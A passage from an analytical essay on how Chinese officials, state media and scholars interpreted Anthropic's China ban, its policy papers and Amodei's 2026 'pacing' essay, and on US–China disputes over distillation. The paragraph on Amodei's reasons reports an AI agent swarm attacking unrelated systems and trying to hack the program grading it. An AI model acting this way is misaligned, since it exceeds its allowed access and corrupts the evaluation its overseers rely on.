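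Still, in the second article they clearly distinguished the company from the state. They described Washington as the government that Anthropic was trying to use, and they advised Anthropic to cut its prices. Jervis's hypothesis would lead us to expect a ministry's newspaper to treat the two as one. There may also have been a diplomatic reason for the distinction, since Trump was in Beijing when the policy paper came out, and blaming a company allowed the newspaper to attack the proposals without attacking his government. The article is also a signed column in English, so it doesn't commit the ministry to anything.

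Other Chinese writers distinguished less sharply between Anthropic and the US government. A chronology from Fudan University lists Anthropic's paper directly after a memorandum on US agencies' cooperation with AI companies, and a House committee's bill on chipmaking equipment. A reader could easily take all three for parts of one campaign, though the chronology doesn't say that Washington was behind the paper.

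### The valuation version

In June 2026, researchers at Fudan's centre for AI governance made the most developed argument about investors. They were writing about texts Anthropic released after the May paper, but their reasoning also applies to that paper.

On 4 June, Anthropic called for leading AI laboratories to be able to slow down or pause together. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by Yao Xu and four colleagues, pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public three days earlier. A week before the filing, the company had raised 65 billion dollars at a valuation of 965 billion. The paper argued that safety sets Anthropic's brand apart and adds to its valuation, and that its warnings also work as advertising. For instance, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code recently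 added to its own software. Anthropic meant this as evidence that AI might soon improve itself, but it also suggests to investors that the product is very good.

The timing of the earlier episodes also fits the commercial reading. The May paper came out less than two weeks before the $65 billion round, and Anthropic announced the ownership ban in the same week as a $13 billion one. But Anthropic raises money so often that many of its publications will fall close to a funding round. Amodei's position on China also predates the share sale. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025), he was already calling for technology sanctions on China before the ban.

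Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao and Guo Borui, appeared two days before the pause article. It examined a policy essay in which Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of models above a certain level of computing power. Yao and Guo thought this would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers, while Anthropic had already paid for much of the necessary work. The argument is only partly convincing, because a threshold based on computing power would exempt most universities and small companies. The burden would fall mainly on large developers, including those that publish open-weight models.

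In August, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, took up the investor theme, describing Anthropic as "selling a story" about AI and productivity ahead of its share sale. But the same post credits Claude models with the top three places on leading rankings and says that 39 per cent of the world's developers use Anthropic's programming tool, which gives reason to doubt that Anthropic is hiding weakness. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) noted that the account often signals official thinking. It also reported that the post accused the US government of having "repeatedly retreated" from its duty to guard against AI risks, which implies that Washington controls Anthropic too little.

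### American critics

Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, also thought the May paper was bad advice, but mainly because he considered its assumptions wrong. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compared the company to a church that won't consider contrary evidence.

Ding's main objections were about timing. In January 2025, Amodei had expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027, but the paper gave 2028. Ding joked that this technology is always two years away. He also disputed Anthropic's claim that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". He had found in his research that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change economies and armed forces. Electricity, for example, changed armies slowly, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubted that China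 would put AI to use faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses had adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

If AI changes the balance of power by 2028, a temporary lead could be decisive and chip controls may be justified. If it takes ten years or more, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have encouraged it to do so. Ding's research has held up better than his joke. Claude's share of Anthropic's code suggests that capabilities are advancing quickly, at least in software, but it doesn't show how quickly an army can reorganise itself around them.

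Ding comes close to attributing Anthropic's position to sincere belief, though he thinks the belief is unfounded. He also suspects some commercial motive. He wrote that Anthropic uses urgency "for its own purposes", and he questioned whether a company that had paid 1.5 billion dollars to settle claims over pirated books should complain about copying. He added that many of the people best qualified to criticise the paper now work for Anthropic or hope to.

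Transformer's history of the race argument is closer to what Liang and Hu wrote. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with a warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The researcher Samm Sacks called it an "open secret" in Washington that anyone can get something done by attaching the word China to it.

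Anthropic only partly fits this pattern. The companies in these examples used China to argue against being regulated. Anthropic used China to argue for export restrictions, and it also supported AI transparency laws in California and New York. The Fudan researchers could reply that such laws suit a company that already complies with them. But the laws still bind Anthropic, whereas OpenAI had asked Washington to override state AI laws.

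### The argument from lost revenue

The main objection to the commercial reading is that the ban cost Anthropic money. A company that was only posturing would be less likely to give up paying customers than to issue a warning, which costs nothing, so the ban is better evidence of sincerity.

The strength of the evidence depends on how much Anthropic lost, and all the figures come from Anthropic. In September 2025, an executive estimated the loss in the "low hundreds of millions". In February 2026, Amodei put it at "several hundred million dollars" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), while defending the company's patriotism against the Pentagon. The real loss may be smaller, because some of the banned customers never left. KrASIA's *Anthropic’s China ban seen as low impact* (2025) reported in October 2025 that people were still reaching Claude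 through relay sites, which pass on requests from users Anthropic would block. Bloomberg wrote in August 2026 that the ban did not seem to have effectively stopped Chinese companies from using Claude. Anthropic could also afford the loss, having just raised 13 billion dollars.

But Anthropic kept trying to enforce the ban. It stepped up detection after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance were getting access through overseas entities and cloud services, according to Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* described identity checks and account closures under an updated version of the rule. These efforts suggest that Anthropic wanted more than publicity, since it could have announced the ban and kept the revenue by not enforcing it.

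The ban also gave rivals a chance to gain customers, which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic meant to block them. KrASIA reported that the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot AI were trying to win over the users Anthropic had turned away, and Anthropic had expected to lose some business to competitors.

One reply is that Anthropic was trying to win favour in Washington. It had a Defense Department contract worth 200 million dollars (Gioino, 2026), about as much as the lost revenue. But it won the contract in July 2025, two months before the ban, so the ban can at most have helped to keep it. Amodei did try to use the ban in this way in his February statement, where he listed it among the things Anthropic had done for America's lead in AI, even against its own short-term interest. In the same statement he refused the Pentagon's terms, and a week later the department confirmed that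 it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). A company that cared mainly about government favour would probably have given way. Yao and Guo suggest that Anthropic later supported export controls to repair the relationship, which is possible, but Anthropic had already supported them before the relationship was damaged.

The better reply is that the ban protects Anthropic from being copied. A customer who pays for Claude and uses its answers to train a competing model may cost Anthropic far more than it pays. Turning that customer away is then ordinary business, and the lost revenue doesn't show that Anthropic is sincere. Anthropic had this motive from the start, since it named distillation as a danger when it announced the ban. The stakes have grown since then. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question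 for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) framed the question for investors as how well Anthropic could defend its lead against Chinese companies, and whether Washington could help.

Copying doesn't explain the whole rule, though, because the ban applies to every company with majority Chinese ownership, including those that will never train a model. Anthropic may have chosen a blanket rule because it can't tell in advance which customers will copy. But its stated fear, that Beijing can compel any company under its control to cooperate, explains the rule's breadth more directly.

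## Both motives at once: the September 2026 essay on slowing AI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down and the United States to hold China back. Chinese critics could say the measures against China were meant to weaken Anthropic's competitors, as they had said of its May policy paper. The call to slow down was harder to explain that way, because it would also limit Anthropic.

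### The case for pacing and the measures against China

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were now helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack into the program that graded its work. The attack hurt nobody, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

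He had seen little sense in a pause when people proposed one in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or launch cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. By 2026 he thought that researchers could learn a great deal from models and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps, which did not include a halt to training:

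1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some agreements of this kind are legally difficult.
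3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that those governments comply.

If only companies in democracies slow down, Chinese developers can catch up. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei therefore wanted Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking tools out of China, stop smugglers, and prevent Chinese developers from using foreign data centres remotely. Amodei also wanted action against distillation and against the theft of model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy of a model.

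Amodei expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. But he wrote that pacing AI development globally would require cooperation with China, which he described as the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI. So he wanted the United States to hold China back and to win its agreement to slow down.

### A commentary, a news report and a ministry's answer

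The Global Times responded first, on 13 September, with a short commentary in Chinese headlined *瞄准中国AI!美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (roughly, "Targeting China's AI! America's 'technology right' serves up a Cold War playbook"). Reuters and the Associated Press (AP) called it an editorial, but a repost by Beijing Daily credits only the newspaper's account and doesn't label it an editorial. Either way, it isn't a statement of the government's position.

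The writer agreed that AI poses real risks to all of humanity, including loss of control, but argued that Amodei was using safety to disguise an effort to contain China. The writer said the true agenda was to curb China's AI, "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from global AI governance, in the translation Reuters used for The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). As evidence, the writer cited Amodei's warning that democracies must not be naive about China and his measures on chips, distillation and stolen weights.

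The commentary describes Amodei's plan as choking off China first and negotiating a conditional joint slowdown later, which is close to what he proposed. The charge that he wanted to exclude China from governance is weaker, because he asked for cooperation with China and wrote that his three steps did not have to follow a strict order. Protecting model weights from theft is also an odd example of containment, since it harms Chinese developers only if some of them benefit from the theft.

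The commentary gives little evidence that Washington was involved in the essay. It likens the essay to "Silicon Peace", which it describes as an American initiative that excludes China, but a resemblance doesn't show government involvement. The headline's label, "technology right", is more misleading. Chinese scholars use it for Silicon Valley's pro-Trump wing, and Amodei had spent much of the year in conflict with the Trump administration. The label suits Elon Musk, who endorsed the essay, much better. It also hides the quarrel between Anthropic and the government, the kind of division Jervis expected foreign observers to miss.

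Beijing Daily had reposted the commentary by 17:36 Beijing time on Sunday, which was 5:36 a.m. in Washington. The best evidence against a government motive is that Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown that same day, but he almost certainly did so some hours later, so the writer can't fairly be faulted for leaving it out.

By the next day, the Global Times had offered another explanation in an English news report whose headline blamed the company. People's Daily Online reposted it as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The Chinese text stressed Washington and the English text stressed money, the reverse of the paper's first reports on Stargate, so the paper does not always give foreign readers the geopolitical explanation.

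Like the paper's Chinese coverage of Stargate, the English report relied heavily on doubts from Western sources. It quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, via the BBC, accusing Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. It also cited AP on Anthropic and OpenAI's preparations for stock-market listings. It presented The Atlantic as another doubter, although the passages it quoted describe what sceptics would think of the essay without endorsing their view.

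On Monday 14 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the essay. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an AP story carried by ABC News. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, paraphrased him as adding that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI for the good of everyone.

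Guo's answer leaves unclear whom and what he was criticizing. "Fearmongering" could mean Amodei's warnings about AI or his warnings about China. "Confrontation" suggests governments, while "vicious competition" could describe governments or companies. In the remarks that AP and Qi reported, Guo did not name Anthropic or Washington, or threaten any countermeasure.

He may have been careful because Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump in Washington ten days later. The ministry had been sharper with Anthropic earlier that month. Asked about the company's report on alleged China-linked activities, it said it "firmly" opposed smears against China, the Global Times reported.

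Stan described a much stronger official response, in which China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI and treated an executive's blog post as White House policy. If his account is accurate, this would be the clearest case covered so far of Chinese officials reading a company statement as evidence of US government intent.

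There is reason to doubt that the commerce ministry commented on the essay, since neither AP nor Reuters reported it. AP did report that the ministry had accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", but in reply to an advisory on copying that three US agencies had issued the week before. Stan may have presented the ministry's answer about that advisory as a response to Amodei's essay. Until someone produces the ministry's transcript with the question in it, Guo's answer is the only official response that can safely be cited.

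### Three experts, three explanations

The three researchers in the Global Times report disagreed about whose interests the essay served, contrary to Stan's claim that they said the same thing as the ministry in softer words.

Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, gave a mainly commercial explanation. She said Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic on cost, performance and popularity with developers worldwide, so Amodei wanted to protect his company's advantage by restricting Chinese companies' access to American technology. She acknowledged that he had other considerations too.

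The competition she described is real. Qi quoted a JPMorgan analysis that found two Chinese models released that summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came close to the best American models while remaining free to download and much cheaper to run. But Xiao's explanation covers only the measures against China, not Amodei's call for American companies, including his own, to slow down.

The words "hostile" and "groundless" in the headline came from Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator. He called the essay contradictory because Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over it. He also said Amodei's position reflected the views of some people in the United States, including certain officials, who want to contain China.

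This is a modest claim about the government. People can share a view with officials without taking instructions from them, and by saying "certain", Xiang allows that other officials may disagree. The report's example was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had called America's lead over China critical. His remark shows that he and Amodei shared a goal, but not that he wanted AI companies to slow down.

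The contradiction is also less clear than Xiang suggested. A government can try to stay ahead of a rival while negotiating with it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. The practical objection is stronger, because China has little reason to slow down under an arrangement designed to keep it behind.

Liu Shaoshan directs work on embodied AI, meaning AI for robots and other machines, at a research institute in Shenzhen. The report says he once worked with Amodei. He was the only one of the three to argue that the essay served both the American state and the company.

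Only Xiang, the commentator, connected the essay directly to American officials, while Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, mainly discussed the company. Jervis's hypothesis would predict this difference if Xiao knows the United States better than Xiang does. The evidence is weak because it comes from only three people and a reporter chose the quotations.

### Liu's dual-purpose reading

Liu began with the incentives of technology companies. In the short term, he said, they gain from making AI look more powerful, mysterious and even dangerous than it is. His argument then runs as follows:

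1. An executive says that AI will decide national security, competition between countries and perhaps the future of civilisation.
2. If people believe this, they stop seeing an AI company as an ordinary business and start to see it as "strategic infrastructure".
3. The company becomes more important to policymakers, new competitors find it harder to enter the industry, and investors value the company more highly.
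4. The same story about a Chinese threat also helps the United States in its competition with China.

In Liu's dual-purpose reading, the political purpose supports the commercial one, because the company is worth more if people think it matters to national security. This explains why a company might advertise the dangers of its own product, which Xiao's argument doesn't. Liu still said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

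Amodei himself mentioned both interests, writing that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But he named them as things a slowdown should not damage, and someone who cared only about safety would need to offer the same assurance to persuade companies and the government.

Evidence for the commercial motive also comes from outside China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market and had just had two profitable quarters. If every competitor slows down equally, the leader stays in front. Karpf's main objection, however, was that the industry should not regulate itself, and that objection holds even if Amodei is sincere.

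Liu may mean only that talk of a Chinese threat benefits both the government and AI companies, which is probably true but doesn't show why Amodei wrote the essay. Or he may mean that Amodei wrote it for those benefits, which is a claim about Amodei's motive and could be wrong.

Evidence against a dual motive would have to come from cases where one or both interests pointed the other way. Several kinds would count:

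- Anthropic keeps pressing for a slowdown after the president has rejected it. This would count against a wish to serve US strategy, though not against a commercial motive.
- Anthropic accepts rules that cost it more than they cost its competitors. This would count against the commercial motive.
- Outside evaluators publish findings that hurt Anthropic's reputation or share price, and Anthropic lets them stay. This would be awkward for both parts of Liu's argument.

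The evidence so far is mixed. In November, Amodei asked for legislation that would include speed limits on AI development (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), so Trump's opposition had not silenced him. He also reported that evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic. It is unknown whether he would keep them after a damaging report, and the law he asked for doesn't exist, so it hasn't burdened the company. He still wanted export controls, a position that fits sincere belief and commercial interest equally well.

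On 30 November OpenAI made its own proposal for limits on AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, under "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace"). Liu's argument about valuations would apply to OpenAI too. But someone who thinks the essay was really about chip controls should object less to a call for limits that doesn't include such controls. Chinese commentary on the two proposals could therefore help show whether critics object to the restrictions on China or distrust any American company that talks about danger.

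### What Washington did about each part of the essay

If Amodei had been speaking for the government, its conduct should have matched his requests. Some of it did.

| What Amodei asked for | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| A slower pace of development | Trump dismissed the idea, and House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium |
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight |
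| No powerful chips or chipmaking equipment for China | Export controls remained in force |
| Action against distillation | Three agencies had accused Chinese developers of malicious copying a few days before the essay |
| Coordination with China | Trump and Xi agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents |

On the pace of AI development, Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers and that he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". At the end of September he gathered technology executives at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized his terms to them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

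The accord with six companies, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), did overlap with the essay. Amodei wrote in November that the accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. So the administration refused to slow anything down but accepted a voluntary version of some of his safety checks. Amodei had wanted governments to require other leading companies to admit evaluators.

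The match is closer on China, but it doesn't show that the government was behind the essay. Anthropic had argued for chip controls for years, including under Biden. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was urging tighter controls while the US government hardened its own position.

Anthropic also wanted tighter chip controls than it was getting. Around the same time, Asia Society described a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill that would write tighter controls on advanced chips into law. Supporters would have less need for such a law if they trusted the administration to keep controls tight.

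A Chinese reader who took the essay as a statement of US policy would therefore have been right about copying, roughly right about chips and wrong about the pace of AI. The essay matched government intent on restraining China, but not on its main proposal, which was to restrain American companies.

### Can opposite positions both be containment?

By 16 September, the disagreement between Amodei and the government was public. Qi's article in the Global Times that day quoted experts who called it superficial. In their view, those who wanted to slow AI down and those who refused a moratorium both wanted to contain China and preserve American hegemony.

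Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that US officials wanted to uphold American hegemony and that companies used talk of slowing down to put pressure on China. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the companies' warnings a story meant to protect the interests of capital. He also thought they were a face-saving excuse for firms whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

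The experts were right that both camps want to keep America's edge over China. Johnson opposed a moratorium because America would lose that edge, and Amodei proposed chip controls so that America could slow down without losing it.

But people who share a goal can still conflict over how to reach it, and this conflict mattered to China because its developers would have time to catch up if American companies slowed down and chips got past the controls. This is presumably why Leavy, a critic writing for a Western audience, could call the plan a gift to China even though the Global Times had called it a Cold War playbook.

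The experts' argument can also be tested only if some American position would count against it. If both speeding up and slowing down AI are containment, a Chinese reader can't infer an American's attitude to China from their view on the pace of AI. Views on chips are more informative. Nvidia has called the chip controls misguided, so it doesn't fit easily into a shared push to contain China, and Qi's experts did not mention it.

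Ma made one testable prediction, that no company would actually slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Amodei's evaluators don't disprove this, since a company can let outsiders watch its work without slowing down. If Anthropic delayed a finished model for safety reasons while its competitors released theirs, Ma would be wrong about at least one company.

### Cooperating on safety under chip controls

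The essay appeared twelve days before Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington, which gave its demand for cooperation practical relevance. Lizzi Lee, who studies China at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told AP that Beijing had an obvious question: if the United States wants Chinese cooperation on the safety of the most advanced AI while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

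Chinese participants had raised similar complaints in July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended and wrote about it for Asia Society, found that export controls and American blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main grievance. The most common request was for Washington to take companies off those lists. People he spoke to were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

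Several also argued that if safety were an American priority, Washington would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, because laboratories short of it are more likely to cut corners on testing. This is plausible up to a point, but Graylin also found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as obeying regulations and gave little priority to the danger of losing control of AI. Such laboratories might well spend any extra chips on training better models rather than on more testing.

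Graylin expected proposals based on the risk of losing control of AI to get little support from Chinese regulators, who were more concerned with keeping AI-generated content within state rules. He thought joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI was more promising. Amodei had built much of his case on a swarm of agents that its makers could not control, so his essay might have won little support in Beijing even without the chip measures.

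But Chinese leaders had shown some concern about the subject. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for a system to manage AI security risks. Xi said during his visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). He sounded closer to Amodei on that point than Trump did.

The summit produced a limited agreement on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and had scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". AP's account of the results mentions no limit on the speed of AI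 development and no change to chip controls.

An incident channel is a partial answer to Lee's question, because it requires neither country to slow down or give up an advantage. Speakers at the Shanghai conference had made a similar suggestion, for shared definitions of AI incidents and a common way to report them. They cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while expecting to remain enemies.

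Beijing's decision to join the channel is fairly weak evidence of how Chinese leaders read the essay and what they believed about Amodei. They would have had less reason to agree to a safety channel with Trump two weeks later if they had believed that American talk of AI safety was only a cover for containment. But they may have distinguished the president from a company whose advice he had just rejected, and a way to avoid accidents is worth having whatever the other side's motives are.

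Slowing AI down together would be much harder. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would not accept a pacing deal that left it permanently in second place. They wanted Washington to use the threat of throttling Chinese AI as leverage for a deal that both countries could accept. In November, Amodei welcomed the incident channel but still wanted the United States to maintain export controls while it pursued coordination with China.

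## Companies as a source of policy: the accusations of copying

On 9 September 2026, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing technological hegemony in AI. The ministry was answering three US agencies that had accused Chinese developers of copying American models. Stan apparently took the remark for a reply to Amodei's essay, which appeared three days later.

OpenAI had made that accusation in January 2025, long before any of those agencies did. The dispute is therefore a good test of whether companies' claims about China become US policy, and whether Chinese ministries respond before that happens.

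### Distillation and the argument about access

Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is "a widely used and legitimate training method", since developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It objected to how Chinese developers had obtained Claude's answers, saying they had used resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

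Some of the alleged requests were more useful for training than an ordinary chat. Anthropic said DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers and to write out step by step the reasoning behind a finished answer. Each request looks harmless on its own, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared the search for them to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Anthropic relied on internet addresses and account data, some of which it said matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. It published totals and a description of its methods but not the records, so outsiders can't check its claims.

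In much of the argument since then, the two sides have addressed different issues. Chinese officials defend distillation as a normal technique and hardly mention the fake accounts and evaded restrictions that their American accusers complain about. The accusers mostly accept that distillation itself is normal.

### From OpenAI's statement to an FBI advisory

After DeepSeek's R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese companies were "constantly trying to distill" leading American models and that OpenAI had to work closely with the US government to protect them, but gave no details about DeepSeek. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said on television that there was "substantial evidence" against the company. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he was referring to OpenAI's evidence,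 so at that point an official was passing on a company's claim.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude. It counted over 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, and asked for a coordinated response from industry and policymakers.

Exactly two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, published a White House memo on the subject. He wrote that "the US government has information" about industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, according to Alper and Khanna. He told agencies to share intelligence with AI companies and look for ways to hold the foreigners accountable. The Next Web noted, however, that the memo was not binding and announced no sanctions. The State Department then told its missions worldwide to raise the issue with other governments. Its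 cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused.

In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks, The Standard reported. Export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation on this scale, according to Osmonbekov, so Anthropic was asking for something new. Asia Times reported that the company wanted Congress to penalise the firms responsible, make it easier for AI companies to share intelligence and close loopholes in the chip controls.

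Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, and American technology shares fell, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on companies that stole from American models. The next day, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Moonshot had already denied building K3 that way.

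On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued their joint advisory. They named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, and listed the American models each had allegedly targeted, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

| American act | Official Chinese reply |
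|---|---|
| January 2025: OpenAI's statement, repeated by Sacks | None known on copying |
| 23 February 2026: Anthropic accuses three developers | Mao Ning, 24 February: "I'm not familiar with that" |
| 23 April: Kratsios memo | Guo Jiakun, 24 April: "utterly groundless" |
| 10 June: Anthropic's letter about Alibaba | None known |
| No single act; spoken after the memo and the cable | Liu Bin, 18 July: "Some countries hype up distillation" |
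| 21–22 July: Bessent's threat and Kratsios's charge against Moonshot | Lin Jian, 23 July: against "politicizing" technology. Commerce ministry, 27 July: "hegemonic behavior" |
| 8 September: FBI, NSA and CISA advisory | Mao Ning, 9 September: "false allegations". Commerce ministry, 9 September: a promise of countermeasures |
| October: ban on Chinese AI in federal civilian agencies; sanctions over trade secrets | Commerce ministry, 20 October: "all necessary measures" |

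### Whom the commerce ministry blames

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a full translation of the July statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The reporter asked about threats by "high-level U.S. government officials". The spokesperson blamed "the U.S. side" and named no official, agency or company, not even Anthropic, whose model Moonshot had allegedly copied.

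The ministry said the motive was hegemony. CSET translates its phrase as "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere", while a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism uses "artificial intelligence hegemonism". The second is closer to the Chinese *baquan zhuyi*, a term Chinese officials have long used for the conduct of great powers. That term is hard to reconcile with the idea that the officials were doing a company a favour.

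The statement cites American businesses in support of China's position. The spokesperson said that nearly 200 US start-ups had urged their government not to cut off Chinese open-source models, and that some large multinationals had also defended the use of these models. The statement does not mention the American companies that had asked for a crackdown. Officials probably knew about these companies' complaints, since a reporter had asked the foreign ministry about Anthropic's accusation in February. Contrary to Jervis's hypothesis, the ministry noticed that Americans were divided and cited only the side that supported its position.

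The ministry cited how quickly Chinese models had followed American ones as evidence that Moonshot and others had not copied, presumably reasoning that nobody could have copied a model in so little time. Anthropic said in February that MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If correct, this undermines the ministry's argument.

In its September statement, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) still accused the US of pursuing technological hegemony, but it now also discussed the interests and conduct of American companies. It said the US was tying "the interests of certain companies and capital to national security" by issuing the advisory through security agencies. It also said that certain American AI companies were abusing their position by putting unfair terms in their user agreements, "such as broad geographic restrictions". The ministry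 suspected that the accusations of distillation were meant to endorse those terms. The Chinese verb for "endorse" here, *beishu*, is the same one Li Zheng had used for Trump's support of Stargate.

This authoritative text says that the US government wants hegemony, that the companies want a monopoly, and that the government lends the companies its authority. It does not name Anthropic, and OpenAI also keeps its services out of China, but the complaint fits Anthropic's ownership ban well. A year earlier, the Chinese foreign ministry had said it was not familiar with that ban.

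Xinhua's English summary, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), kept the passages on hegemony and computing power but dropped the one on companies and their terms. Readers who relied on it could easily have concluded that Beijing blamed only the American state.

The ministry's threats also changed. In July it promised "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests, a promise that commits it to very little. In September it said China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if the US suppressed Chinese AI companies under the pretext of fighting distillation.

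In October the US ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, having recently imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. The ministry's reply, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), returned to the phrase "all necessary measures" and named no countermeasure. Beijing may have been preparing one, or it may not have considered these sanctions the kind it had warned about; Xinhua didn't say whether they concerned distillation. Still, the September warning looks closer to the bluster that Weiss and Dafoe studied than to a commitment.

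### Who gets an answer

In the table, government acts get replies but company claims mostly don't. The best evidence is two questions AFP asked the foreign ministry. On 24 February, AFP asked about Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and Mao Ning said only that she was not familiar with it (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026* (2026)). In July, AFP asked about a White House official's accusation that Moonshot had copied an American model. Lin Jian gave a paragraph on China's self-reliance and said that China opposed "politicizing and instrumentalizing trade and tech issues" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 23, 2026* (2026)).

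The charge was similar and Moonshot was among the accused both times, but the first accuser was a company and the second was the government. A lack of questions from reporters could explain the ministry's silence about OpenAI's submission in March 2025, but not its silence in February, when AFP did ask.

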